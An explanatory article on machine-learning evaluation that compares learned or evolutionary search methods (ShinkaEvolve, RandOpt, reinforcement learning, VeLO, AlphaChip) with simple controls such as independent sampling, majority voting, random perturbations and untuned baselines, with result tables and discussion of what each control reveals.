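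| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
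| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five and lost on two, while it beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four. It beat both on the second autocorrelation inequality, Erdős overlap and circle packing.

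Sequential sampling uses feedback, since its prompts contain earlier programs and their scores, but it lacks ShinkaEvolve's archive, selection of promising parents and most of its settings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these features are unnecessary than that feedback is unnecessary.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A second run might have changed several of the close results. The comparison seems fair otherwise, since the researchers tuned ShinkaEvolve's settings and one of its developers helped with the runs. But on the kissing number (how many equal spheres can touch a central one), all three methods fell far short of 592, the best result known before AlphaEvolve, so beating ShinkaEvolve there is little evidence that a method can find new mathematics.

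Saved programs also show how sampling would have done on smaller budgets. If c of n saved programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a random set of k includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With 4 successes among 2,000 programs, a budget of 500 has a 68% chance of including one. By this method and a similar one for sequential sampling, Gideoni and colleagues found that both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. The estimates are uncertain when there are only a few successes, because one more or one fewer changes them a lot.

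The baselines also did well outside mathematics. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in six, but independent sampling beat it in only two. Almost no program in these competitions ran without errors at first, so in both baselines the model also had to read the error messages and repair its code, which is another use of feedback.

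### Hints and problem statements

Two systems with equal budgets can start with different amounts of information about the problem. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing suggests placing larger circles in the middle, placing circles at the corners and edges, and using a specific software library. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with these hints and in one of three runs with a plain prompt. If the hints made no difference, both failures would still fall among the three plain runs 20% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

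Giving every method the same prompt doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. Gideoni and colleagues used a plain prompt in their main comparison. With ShinkaEvolve's hints, independent and sequential sampling scored 2.626 and 2.621, both worse than with the plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct its typical errors, which other methods may not make. When given a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centers, independent sampling found the same best packing in 1,000 attempts.

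The formulation of the problem mattered even more. In the original version of the uncertainty inequality problem, a program builds a function from only the first four polynomials in a family. The researchers extended this to eight and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then lowered their results from 0.3521 to 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's search had lowered the earlier record of 0.3523 by only 0.0002, so the reformulation gained about 20 times as much as the search. Neither ShinkaEvolve nor the baselines could have made this change.

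This also explains some of the ties. Once every method reaches the best value a formulation allows, the results can't show which method searches better. When the researchers limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

### Agent scaffolds and a majority vote

A scaffold, a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, can score differently each time it is tested, unlike a mathematical bound. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and the older system ADAS to design scaffolds for AIME, with GPT-4.1 nano answering the questions. Each search scored its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions from 2024 and kept the best. As a control, they used a majority vote, asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer.

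On the 2025 questions, all the searched scaffolds did worse than the majority vote. Their accuracy was more than 10% lower than on the 2024 questions, while the vote's was about 5% lower. The newer questions may be harder, but that would affect the vote too. When the researchers ran the searched scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, accuracy was lower than the scores that got them selected, so part of their apparent advantage was luck. In a single run, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one found by independent sampling.

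The researchers then retested the most promising scaffolds with more repetitions before choosing one. With this procedure, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as the ten-answer vote, which needs no search.

### Where feedback pulled ahead

Other experiments with equal numbers of attempts found large gains from feedback. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), an agent has to work out a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The agent revised its solution over 40 iterations and passed 63.7% of tests on average. A single attempt passed 14.6%, the best of 40 independent attempts passed 40.3%, and the most common result among 40 passed 25.5%. Best-of-40 therefore accounts for 52% of the agent's gain over a single attempt, and voting accounts for 22%. Voting does poorly here because the rule the model proposes most often is frequently wrong.

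*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) ran a similar comparison on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users, with ten runs per method. Each method could generate 64 programs with Claude Haiku 4.5. Evolution started with 16 programs, followed by 12 rounds of four revisions. Its results improved throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first samples. The ten runs make this better evidence about search than a comparison with one run per problem, but it covers only one task.

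The most demanding test used far more samples. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time. Each of 50 steps generates 512 programs from eight starting points, mostly earlier solutions that scored well, and then updates the weights. The update weights each program by

exp(βR) / average of exp(βR)

where R is its reward and β sets how strongly training favors the top scores. If βR is 2 higher for one program than another, it counts about 7.4 times as much. This suits a search that needs one excellent program and doesn't care about the average.

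One control was the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model. The other was OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, run with the same number of samples.

| Problem | Better | Best human result | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
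| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |

On Erdős overlap, plain sampling beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. Sampling alone achieved 41% of the trained model's improvement over the human record. It achieved 57% on the second autocorrelation inequality and none on the first, where it fell short of the human result. Reporting only the new Erdős record, without this control, would have overstated the effect of training.

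Sampling did much worse at writing fast code for graphics processors. On one matrix operation, the best of 25,600 sampled programs took 5,390 microseconds on an H100 chip. The trained model's program took 1,161 microseconds, and the best human entry took 1,371.

Feedback can matter so much on such a task because it lets a search keep each improvement it finds. Suppose fast code needs five separate improvements and a fresh attempt includes each with probability 0.1. Only one attempt in 100,000 will include all five, so 25,600 independent attempts have a 23% chance of producing one that does. A search that keeps its improvements needs about ten attempts for each, or 50 in all. This works only if each improvement raises the score on its own. When an improvement helps only in combination with others, the search has no feedback to guide it and loses most of its advantage.

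The sampling control removes both the training and the reuse of earlier solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that updating the weights was essential. OpenEvolve reuses solutions without training, which should help separate the two. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that its prompts grew so long that many responses hit the length limit before finishing. Its scores may therefore understate what reuse can do. The controls also match the number of samples but not the extra computation used to update the weights.

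### Random changes to a model's weights

In these searches, a program was the product. Post-training instead changes a model's weights so that it answers many questions better, and PPO and GRPO do this through hundreds of updates. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested whether random guessing could do the same job. Their method, RandOpt, works as follows:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add small random numbers to all the weights of each copy.
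2. Score every copy on the same 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Have all 50 answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

The copies never exchange information, and no copy improves on another. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where "voting only" means a majority vote over repeated answers from the unchanged model:

| Task | Starting model | Voting only | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
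|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 10.0% | 12.8% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 87.1% |
| MATH-500 | 58.6% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 64.6% | 68.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 69.5% | 74.5% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| USPTO (classify chemical reactions) | 38.5% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 49.7% | 42.3% |

RandOpt beat both learned methods on the three mathematics tasks, came close on MBPP and lost on USPTO. Gan and Isola conclude that small random changes to a well-trained model's weights often produce a model that is better at a given task, and they call these nearby specialists a "thicket". They found that the share of helpful changes grows with model size. On GSM8K, no random change to the 0.5B model matched its original score, while 64% of those to the 32B model did.

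They also checked how much of the gain came from formatting. With a strict answer checker, RandOpt got 86.7% of the GSM8K test questions right. This includes 19.0% of the questions where the starting model had found the answer but hadn't put it in the required place, and 12.3% where the starting model had been wrong. Formatting therefore accounts for about 61% of the newly correct answers. GRPO's gain also came largely from formatting.

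That share doesn't apply to the table above. The same figures imply that the strict checker gave the starting model about 56%, far below the 79.8% in the main results, so the main scoring must have counted many of the misplaced answers as correct. The 12.3% also isn't purely better reasoning, because it compares one answer from the starting model with a vote by 50 copies, and voting alone can correct some wrong answers.

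### Fifty answers against one

Answering with the 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as answering with one model trained with PPO or GRPO. Gan and Isola matched the methods on training computation, although by the formulas and settings they list, PPO used about half as much as RandOpt and GRPO used over six times as much as RandOpt. They did not match the computation used for answering in the main comparison, and they acknowledge that this puts PPO and GRPO at a disadvantage.

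On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, RandOpt reached 85.0%, compared with 69.0% for the model trained with PPO and 68.5% for the one trained with GRPO. With voting over 50 answers, both trained models reached about 79%, which reduces RandOpt's lead from roughly 16 points to 6.

The opposite comparison limits RandOpt to its single best copy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, its MATH-500 score then falls from 59.7% to 48.5%, below GRPO's 54.1%. The starting score was 43.2%, so one copy produces about a third of RandOpt's gain. On GSM8K, one copy produces about half. Gan and Isola avoided most of the loss by training a single model on the 50 copies' responses. That model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, close to RandOpt's 76.4% and above GRPO's 72.1%. However, this step requires ordinary training, and avoiding such training was RandOpt's appeal.

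Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, looked for a better single copy. Their search learns from the scores so far. A statistical model predicts how well untested changes to the weights will do and how uncertain each prediction is, and the search uses both to choose the next change. To keep this manageable, it combines only 64 random directions of change. These are average test scores for the one copy that each method selected:

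| Task and model size | Starting model | 200 random copies | 1,000 random copies | 200 guided copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 0.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.5% | 16.4% | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.5% | 65.8% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.0% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 40.4% |

At the same cost, random copies achieve 58% of the guided search's gain in the first row, 21% in the second and 69% in the third. Guidance helped most of the time, although scores varied by several points between runs. On MATH-500, guided search found copies with higher selection scores than random search, but the chosen copies did slightly worse on the test than the starting model. When no nearby model is better, a stronger search only fits the 200 selection questions more closely.

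The same problem limited the GSM8K gains. In one run, the selection scores of the 200 copies climbed to 88%. Over the last eight points of that climb, accuracy among the top copies stayed near 79% on separate validation questions and near 68% on the test. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the test score of the worst run from about 68.2% to 70.6% and the best from 71.0% to 73.5%.

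Cendra and colleagues also report one exceptional Countdown run with the 3B model, in which the chosen copy scored 34.5%. The average over ten runs was 19.7%, and later runs didn't find a copy that good. A paper based on a single run could have reported either figure.

### Leaving the weights alone

RandOpt is itself a simple control for PPO and GRPO, and its success seemed to support the idea of specialists hidden near the original weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested that explanation by taking away the changes to the weights. They changed only the logits, the raw scores that a language model gives every possible next token before it picks one:

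1. Draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary and multiply it by a noise scale σ.
2. Add these numbers to the logits at every step and on every question, and always pick the token with the highest total.
3. Repeat with new random numbers until there are 1,000 sets, and score each set on 200 questions.
4. Keep the best 50 sets, and take a majority vote over their answers to each new question.

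Each set of random numbers gives the same frozen model a lasting preference for some tokens over others. With a noise scale of 2, a random number of 0.5 multiplies a token's relative probability by e¹, or about 2.7. Nothing inside the network changes, so a gain can't come from specialists in weight space.

Changing the logits raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights with the same number of candidates raised it to 74.7%. The 6.6-point difference is about 20 of the 300 test questions, and it nearly disappears when the weight method gets 5,000 candidates and reaches 80.7%. When both methods got 5,000 candidates, using Gan and Isola's code, 22 of 28 combinations of model and task showed no statistically significant difference. Of the other six, logit changes were better in three and worse in three. The result is good evidence that logit changes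 are enough, but not that they are better than weight changes.

A small change anywhere in the network shifts the logits roughly in proportion to the change, which helps explain the similarity. On Countdown, this linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which changing the weights changed the model's most likely next token. Changing a single block of the network also recovered much of the full gain.

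### What voting explains

The logit method still involves selection and voting, so Dufour and colleagues also tested voting alone. They sampled 50 answers from the unchanged OLMo model at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common one. The last column gives the gain from voting as a share of the gain from changing the weights with 5,000 candidates.

| Task | Starting model | Changed weights | Changed logits | Voting only | Explained share of voting |
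|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 102% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 83% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 115% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 86% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% | 55% |

On this fairly strong model, most of the gain requires neither altered weights nor selection. On 200 new Countdown questions, the selected copies averaged 69.7%, barely above the 69.4% average for random copies. The single best copy gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on the test.

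Gan and Isola also ran a voting control, which appeared to rule out voting as the explanation for RandOpt's gain. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, voting raised the score by only 2.8 points, or 6% of that gain. On the same model and task, Dufour and colleagues' vote raised the score from 13.7% to 56.1%, while changing the weights raised it to 53.5%, so the gain from voting was 107% of the gain from changing the weights. Temperature may partly explain why the two controls differed, since Dufour and colleagues found that choosing the best temperature could add up to 16.9 points on weaker models. A poorly tuned control can understate how much of a gain voting explains, just as a poor prompt can exaggerate the gain from training.

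Voting works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. A vote over 50 answers will then be right more than 99% of the time. If the model is instead right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

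Selection can help in that second situation because it removes candidates that tend to go wrong. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, voting raised the score from 12.5% to 24.9%, while selection and voting together reached 33.2% with changed weights and 40.4% with changed logits. On MBPP, voting lowered the 0.5B model's score from 27.0% to 11.8%. But on GSM8K and MATH-500, the 0.5B model did better with voting alone than with changed weights, so whether selection helps depends on how reliable the model is on the task as well as its size.

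Selection needs candidates that behave consistently. A set of logit changes stays the same on every question, so a good score on 200 questions may predict a good score on others. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for every token, so there is nothing to select and reuse. Voting with selected logit changes therefore differs from plain voting in both the selection and the kind of randomness, and a vote over 50 unselected sets of logit changes separates the two.

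The logit method also has simpler rivals of its own. In image classification, Dufour and colleagues tried it on data that differed from the training data. They compared it with a formula that adds

log(true frequency of the class) − log(predicted frequency of the class)

to the logit of each class, using frequencies from validation images. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, both methods raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 5.0 points. On satellite images, the formula gained 3.7 points in the worst region and the random changes gained 6.2. So the gain on the bird photographs, and over half of the gain on the satellite images, required no random search.

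These results show that RandOpt's success isn't evidence for useful specialists near a model's weights when voting or logit changes produce the same gain. They don't rule out such specialists, because the language experiments stop at 7B parameters and the guided search did find some better single copies. RandOpt's match with PPO and GRPO showed only that their updates were unnecessary for those scores, and it took further controls to explain why RandOpt worked.

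### A constant answer on the chemistry task

The USPTO task is to sort chemical reactions into ten classes, and always naming the most common class scores 31.9%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, voting scored no higher than 6.9% at any temperature. Selecting among copies of the model with changed weights raised the score from 6.3% to 24.9%. However, the selected copies named the most common class on 76% of the questions and still scored below the 31.9% baseline, so the gain is not clear evidence that selection improved the model's ability to classify reactions.

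In the comparison with 5,000 candidates, changed weights and changed logits both scored 31.9% on all three Qwen models. The constant answer therefore accounts for all of the 1.5B model's gain. On OLMo, changed logits scored 42.7%, which beats the constant answer, and with 1,000 candidates each they also beat changed weights, which scored 39.4%. But changed weights had the higher balanced accuracy, which gives all ten classes equal weight, at 29.7% compared with 26.7% for changed logits. Changed logits scored higher on ordinary accuracy because they predicted the most common class more often.

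## Where else has a simple heuristic matched a learned method?

For a simulated robot, the equivalent of a constant answer is standing still. In Humanoid, a standard test for reinforcement learning, a simulated person earns 5 points for every time step without a fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that an earlier paper judged learning speed by how soon a policy reached 2,500 points, a score the simulated person can earn without taking a step.

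Researchers in several other fields have found simple rivals for learned methods, and the rivals exposed different problems:

| Field | Learned method | Simple rival | What the rival exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking | Neural network policies | Random search, or a fixed rhythm | The tests need no neural network, and some need no sensors |
| StarCraft battles | Policies for a team of agents | A policy that sees only the clock | Many battles hardly vary |
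| Molecule design | Neural network generators | Adding one carbon atom | The score doesn't require invention |
| Graph search | A search guided by a trained network | Random numbers in place of the network | The network contributed nothing |
| Training neural networks | A learned update rule | Standard optimizers on default settings | The original tests had too few rivals and familiar tasks |
| Chip layout | Reinforcement learning | Simulated annealing | Possibly a weak original rival (disputed) |

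Random search and simulated annealing also learn from a score, but they count as simple here because they don't use the trained network that was thought to be the reason for the learned method's success.

### Walking without a neural network

Humanoid is one of six popular locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A policy reads the robot's joint positions and speeds and decides how hard to drive each joint. Mania and colleagues replaced the usual neural network with a single matrix of numbers, M, so that each command is just a weighted sum of the sensor readings. They trained it by random search:

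1. Draw several random matrices, each called δ.
2. For each one, run the robot with M + νδ and again with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. Keep the b directions that produced the highest rewards, and update M with the formula below.

M ← M + α / (bσ) × sum of (r₊ − r₋) × δ

r₊ and r₋ are the rewards from the two runs, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and α is the step size. The table compares average rewards with those of PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that also encourages varied actions. The longer runs lasted 2 to 10 million time steps, depending on the task.

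| Task | Random search, 1 million steps | PPO, 1 million steps | Random search, longer run | SAC, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 361 | 110 | | |
| Hopper | 3,047 | 2,300 | 3,306 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,345 | 1,900 | 5,024 | 11,500 |
| Walker2d | 894 | 3,500 | 4,205 | 3,500 |
| Ant | | | 2,072 | 2,500 |

Random search beat PPO on three of four tasks and SAC on two of four. The comparison somewhat favors random search, because the researchers chose its settings using the same three random seeds they report, and they read the PPO and SAC scores off published graphs. During training, they also removed the bonus for staying upright, because random search otherwise learned to stand still. In a larger test with 100 seeds, random search succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks and 20% of the time on Walker2d.

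On Humanoid, random search found policies with rewards above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. Some of its other policies hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Recht argues in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that these tasks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than learning reasonable ways to walk.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensors. Each joint follows a wave:

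target position of joint i = aᵢ × sin(θᵢ + φᵢ) + bᵢ

The three constants set the size of the swing (aᵢ), its timing relative to the other joints (φᵢ) and its center (bᵢ). The angle θᵢ grows at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. An optimizer tunes these constants and the two speeds, about a dozen numbers in all, using only the total reward from each run. The whole motion can then be calculated before the robot starts moving.

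Over ten runs on each of five MuJoCo tasks, the waves did about as well as PPO, which used 800 times as many parameters. SAC did better on every task except Swimmer, so a fixed rhythm can't explain its full score on the others. However, the result changed when the researchers trained SAC and the waves in simulation to make a cat-sized robot run and then tried both on the real robot:

| Method | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
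|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Waves | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulator, which fits Recht's suspicion. Raffin and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for SAC by not varying the simulation during training or adjusting the reward to discourage such commands. In a separate experiment, noise in one sensor quickly lowered SAC's scores, but SAC learned to ignore the sensor when trained with that noise. The waves, however, can't respond when something pushes the robot, so a test with frequent pushes would be better evidence that a policy can keep the robot balanced.

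### StarCraft battles without observations

A policy that ignores its surroundings can also win battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each agent controls one unit of a small army fighting the computer game's built-in opponent, and sees only what is near that unit. Researchers used SMAC to test whether agents could learn to cooperate, and by 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle in most of its 14 scenarios.

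*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) retrained two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, but let each agent see only its own identity number and the time step. Such an agent can't react to an enemy, so it can only learn a schedule, such as moving left for ten steps and then attacking enemy number three.

These blind policies did significantly worse overall, but the gap varied widely. With MAPPO, they matched the normal policies on at least four scenarios and won often on some harder ones. At least one of the two algorithms could learn a good blind policy in all but four scenarios. In one of those four, six units have to block a narrow corridor so that 24 enemies can't surround them.

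Fixed schedules of actions work because every battle in a scenario starts with the same units in the same places, and little happens by chance afterwards. If nothing happened by chance, some fixed schedule would be as good as the best policy that watches the battle. A high win rate in such a scenario therefore shows that the agents found a good schedule, but not that they can adapt to what they see.

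Ellis and colleagues also trained a model to reproduce QMIX's predictions of future reward with all the observations hidden. For most of a battle, its error was only 5–10% of the average prediction. This doesn't prove that QMIX ignored its observations, because the clock may carry much of the same information, as with the partial-input baselines for language.

The researchers then built SMACv2, a new version of the benchmark that picks the units and their starting positions at random before each battle. The blind policy failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO still reached roughly even win rates when the armies were equal, though they won very few battles with 20 units against 23. The control therefore shows that both methods can use observations.

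MAPPO uses information about the whole battlefield during training, while a related algorithm, IPPO, trains each agent independently. The two performed almost identically on the new benchmark, SMACv2, so it remains unclear whether the agents benefit from training as a team. A blind policy could not have revealed this similarity, because it only tests whether agents need to see anything.

### One extra carbon atom

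Neural networks can propose new molecules as drug candidates. A common kind of test checks whether the proposals resemble a set of known molecules without copying them. Renz and colleagues (2019) criticized such tests in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* and introduced AddCarbon, a simple alternative to these networks that adds one carbon atom to a known molecule.

*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the AddCarbon paper, reports that AddCarbon scores almost perfectly on widely used tests of molecule generation. Adding a carbon atom to a known molecule produces one that is absent from the collection of known molecules but still very similar to those in it. The same score from a neural network is therefore no evidence that it has learned useful chemistry.

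Renz and colleagues also studied molecule generators that learn to raise the score from a model that predicts a useful property, such as activity against a disease. Control models trained on the same kind of data gave the resulting molecules much lower scores. This looked like the reward hacking that second judges are used to detect in language models, where the policy learns the quirks of one scorer.

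Langevin and colleagues later challenged that interpretation. *Reinterpreting Goal-Directed Generation Failures as QSAR Model Issues*, a summary of their reply, reports that the scoring models already gave different scores to the original molecules, before any optimization. Suppose one model gives the best known molecules an average score of 0.9 and another gives them 0.6. If a generator's molecules get the same two averages, the gap of 0.3 is not evidence that the generator exploited the first model. A check with a second scorer therefore needs to compare both models' scores on unoptimized examples too. The reply concerns only this experiment and does not affect the AddCarbon result.

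### A graph network replaced by random numbers

AddCarbon replaces a whole learned system, but replacing only the learned part can show whether that part contributes anything. Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) tried this in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*. They tested a method for finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked, which is very hard for large networks.

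The method, which Li, Chen and Koltun published in 2018, trains a graph network to estimate the probability that each point belongs to the set. A search program adds the most probable point, rules out its neighbors and continues down the list, keeping a queue of partial solutions to return to. The program also uses two techniques from KaMIS, a conventional solver. One shrinks the problem before the search, and the other makes small improvements to the solutions.

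Böther and colleagues rewrote the program and replaced the trained network's probabilities with random numbers. These are the average sizes of the sets it found on four collections of difficult or real-world graphs:

| Collection | Trained network | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SATLIB | 426.25 | 426.48 |
| VC-BM | 44.35 | 44.58 |
| DIMACS | 76.49 | 76.51 |
| PPI | 1,002.67 | 1,002.79 |

The random version in this table also managed its queue better, so its tiny lead doesn't show that random numbers are better. But Böther and colleagues also found that random numbers matched the network whenever the program used both KaMIS techniques. Those techniques mattered far more than the network. Without them, and with the original queue handling, the rewritten program solved only 2 of the 500 SATLIB graphs in time, although the network had trained on graphs from that collection. The original program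 solved none.

The network did slightly better than random numbers on small artificial graphs with the KaMIS techniques switched off. Testing only that stripped-down version might have made the network look useful, although it added nothing to the full program. Böther and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the 2018 paper's results, and they tried to contact its authors without success.

A second learned method, Learning What to Defer, also builds its solution with a graph network, but trains the network by reinforcement learning with PPO. In the same control, replacing the network's output with random numbers made the solutions noticeably worse. With the network, the method found nearly optimal solutions on all but one of the collections, without any help from KaMIS. On DIMACS, it took an average of 4 seconds to reach its best solution, while KaMIS took 121.

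That result shows the network contributes something, but not that it is always the best tool. On much larger graphs, with 500,000 points or more, KaMIS found the best solutions and was often over ten times as fast as the other solvers.

### A learned update rule against default settings

VeLO is a learned optimizer in the narrower sense, a network that updates other networks' weights. Its developers used about 4,000 months of processor time to train it on thousands of training runs, hoping that users would no longer have to tune an optimizer.

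*VeLO* compares the learned optimizer of the same name with Adam, the usual hand-designed optimizer, on 83 fairly small tasks, with 15 learning rates tried for Adam on each task. Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14% of them. VeLO also usually beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, even when NAdamW was tuned with 1,000 trials per task. The baselines were therefore well tuned, but the tasks resembled those on which VeLO had trained.

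Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an independent benchmark, covering advertising data, medical scans, photographs and molecules. They ran five standard optimizers with default settings and counted how often each reached a target score within a time limit. Some targets used the training data and others held-out validation data.

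| Optimizer | Training targets reached | Validation targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Adam did much better at reducing training error, which is what VeLO was trained to do, but VeLO did better on new data. Rezk and colleagues suspect that these results are connected, because on several of the tasks, fitting the training data too closely makes a model worse on new data, so a less effective optimizer may have an accidental advantage. They also suggest that Adam's default schedule for lowering the learning rate may have worked better than the tuned version in VeLO's original tests.

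Comparing VeLO with untuned optimizers probably favored it on the validation targets. In an appendix, a photograph-classification run labeled only "tuned" reached 77.5% validation accuracy, compared with 72.9% for VeLO and 71.4% for NAdamW with default settings.

VeLO also has a setting of its own, the number of training steps, which users have to supply. When given 75% of the true number, it reached the training target for advertising data, which it had missed before, but then missed the target for molecules. The claim that it needs no tuning therefore didn't hold on these tasks.

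Later work greatly reduced the computation needed to learn an update rule. *Celo2* learned its rule in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor and leaves the learning rate to the user. With seven learning rates to choose from, it beat AdamW, another relative of Adam, at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes an improved version that beat a well-tuned AdamW on every task, but Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, reached a lower loss on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A comparison with AdamW alone would have shown a clear win for the learned rule.

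A matched compute budget should also include tuning. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), finding good settings for AdamW on one image task took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours, while training the learned optimizer took 0.87 GPU-hours, or about two AdamW runs. If a run with the learned optimizer takes about as much compute as one with AdamW, the learned optimizer uses less in total on a single task when AdamW needs more than three tries. An experienced user who guesses good settings right away would use less compute with AdamW on the first task, but perhaps not over many tasks.

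### The dispute over chip placement

In chip placement, the two sides disagree about whether the critics tested the learned method fairly. Chip designers have to position the macros, which are large blocks such as memories, and the many smaller cells around them. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a Google system, now called AlphaChip, that trains a policy to place the macros one at a time. Once they are all in place and another program has positioned the cells, the policy receives a reward equal to minus the proxy cost:

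proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

A 2021 article in *Nature* reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as human ones on all key measures. It also reported better results than simulated annealing, which changes a layout at random, keeps changes that improve it, and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, though less often as the search goes on.

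In a paper published in 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues concluded that annealing and human experts did better than Google's system. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied on behalf of the system that the critics had not run it as the *Nature* article describes. The critics then repeated and extended their tests in the current version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*:

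| Objection from AlphaChip's developers | What the critics did in the new tests |
|---|---|
| The policy had no pre-training on other chips | Started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024 |
| It had 20 times fewer processes collecting experience | Used 256 instead of 26 (the *Nature* article used 512) |
| It had half as many GPUs | Kept eight, which Google's own documentation recommends |
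| Training stopped too early | Allowed 400 rounds, twice the suggested number |
| The test chips were out of date | Added modern designs, including the one that Google has made public |

The critics also strengthened the annealing. Their version can make two more kinds of change than the one described in *Nature*, and it starts from better layouts. It runs 80 searches at once and periodically replaces the worse ones with copies of the best eight. On one design, this lowered the cost by 26% compared with the critics' own earlier annealing, which shows that even a simple baseline can be badly under-tuned.

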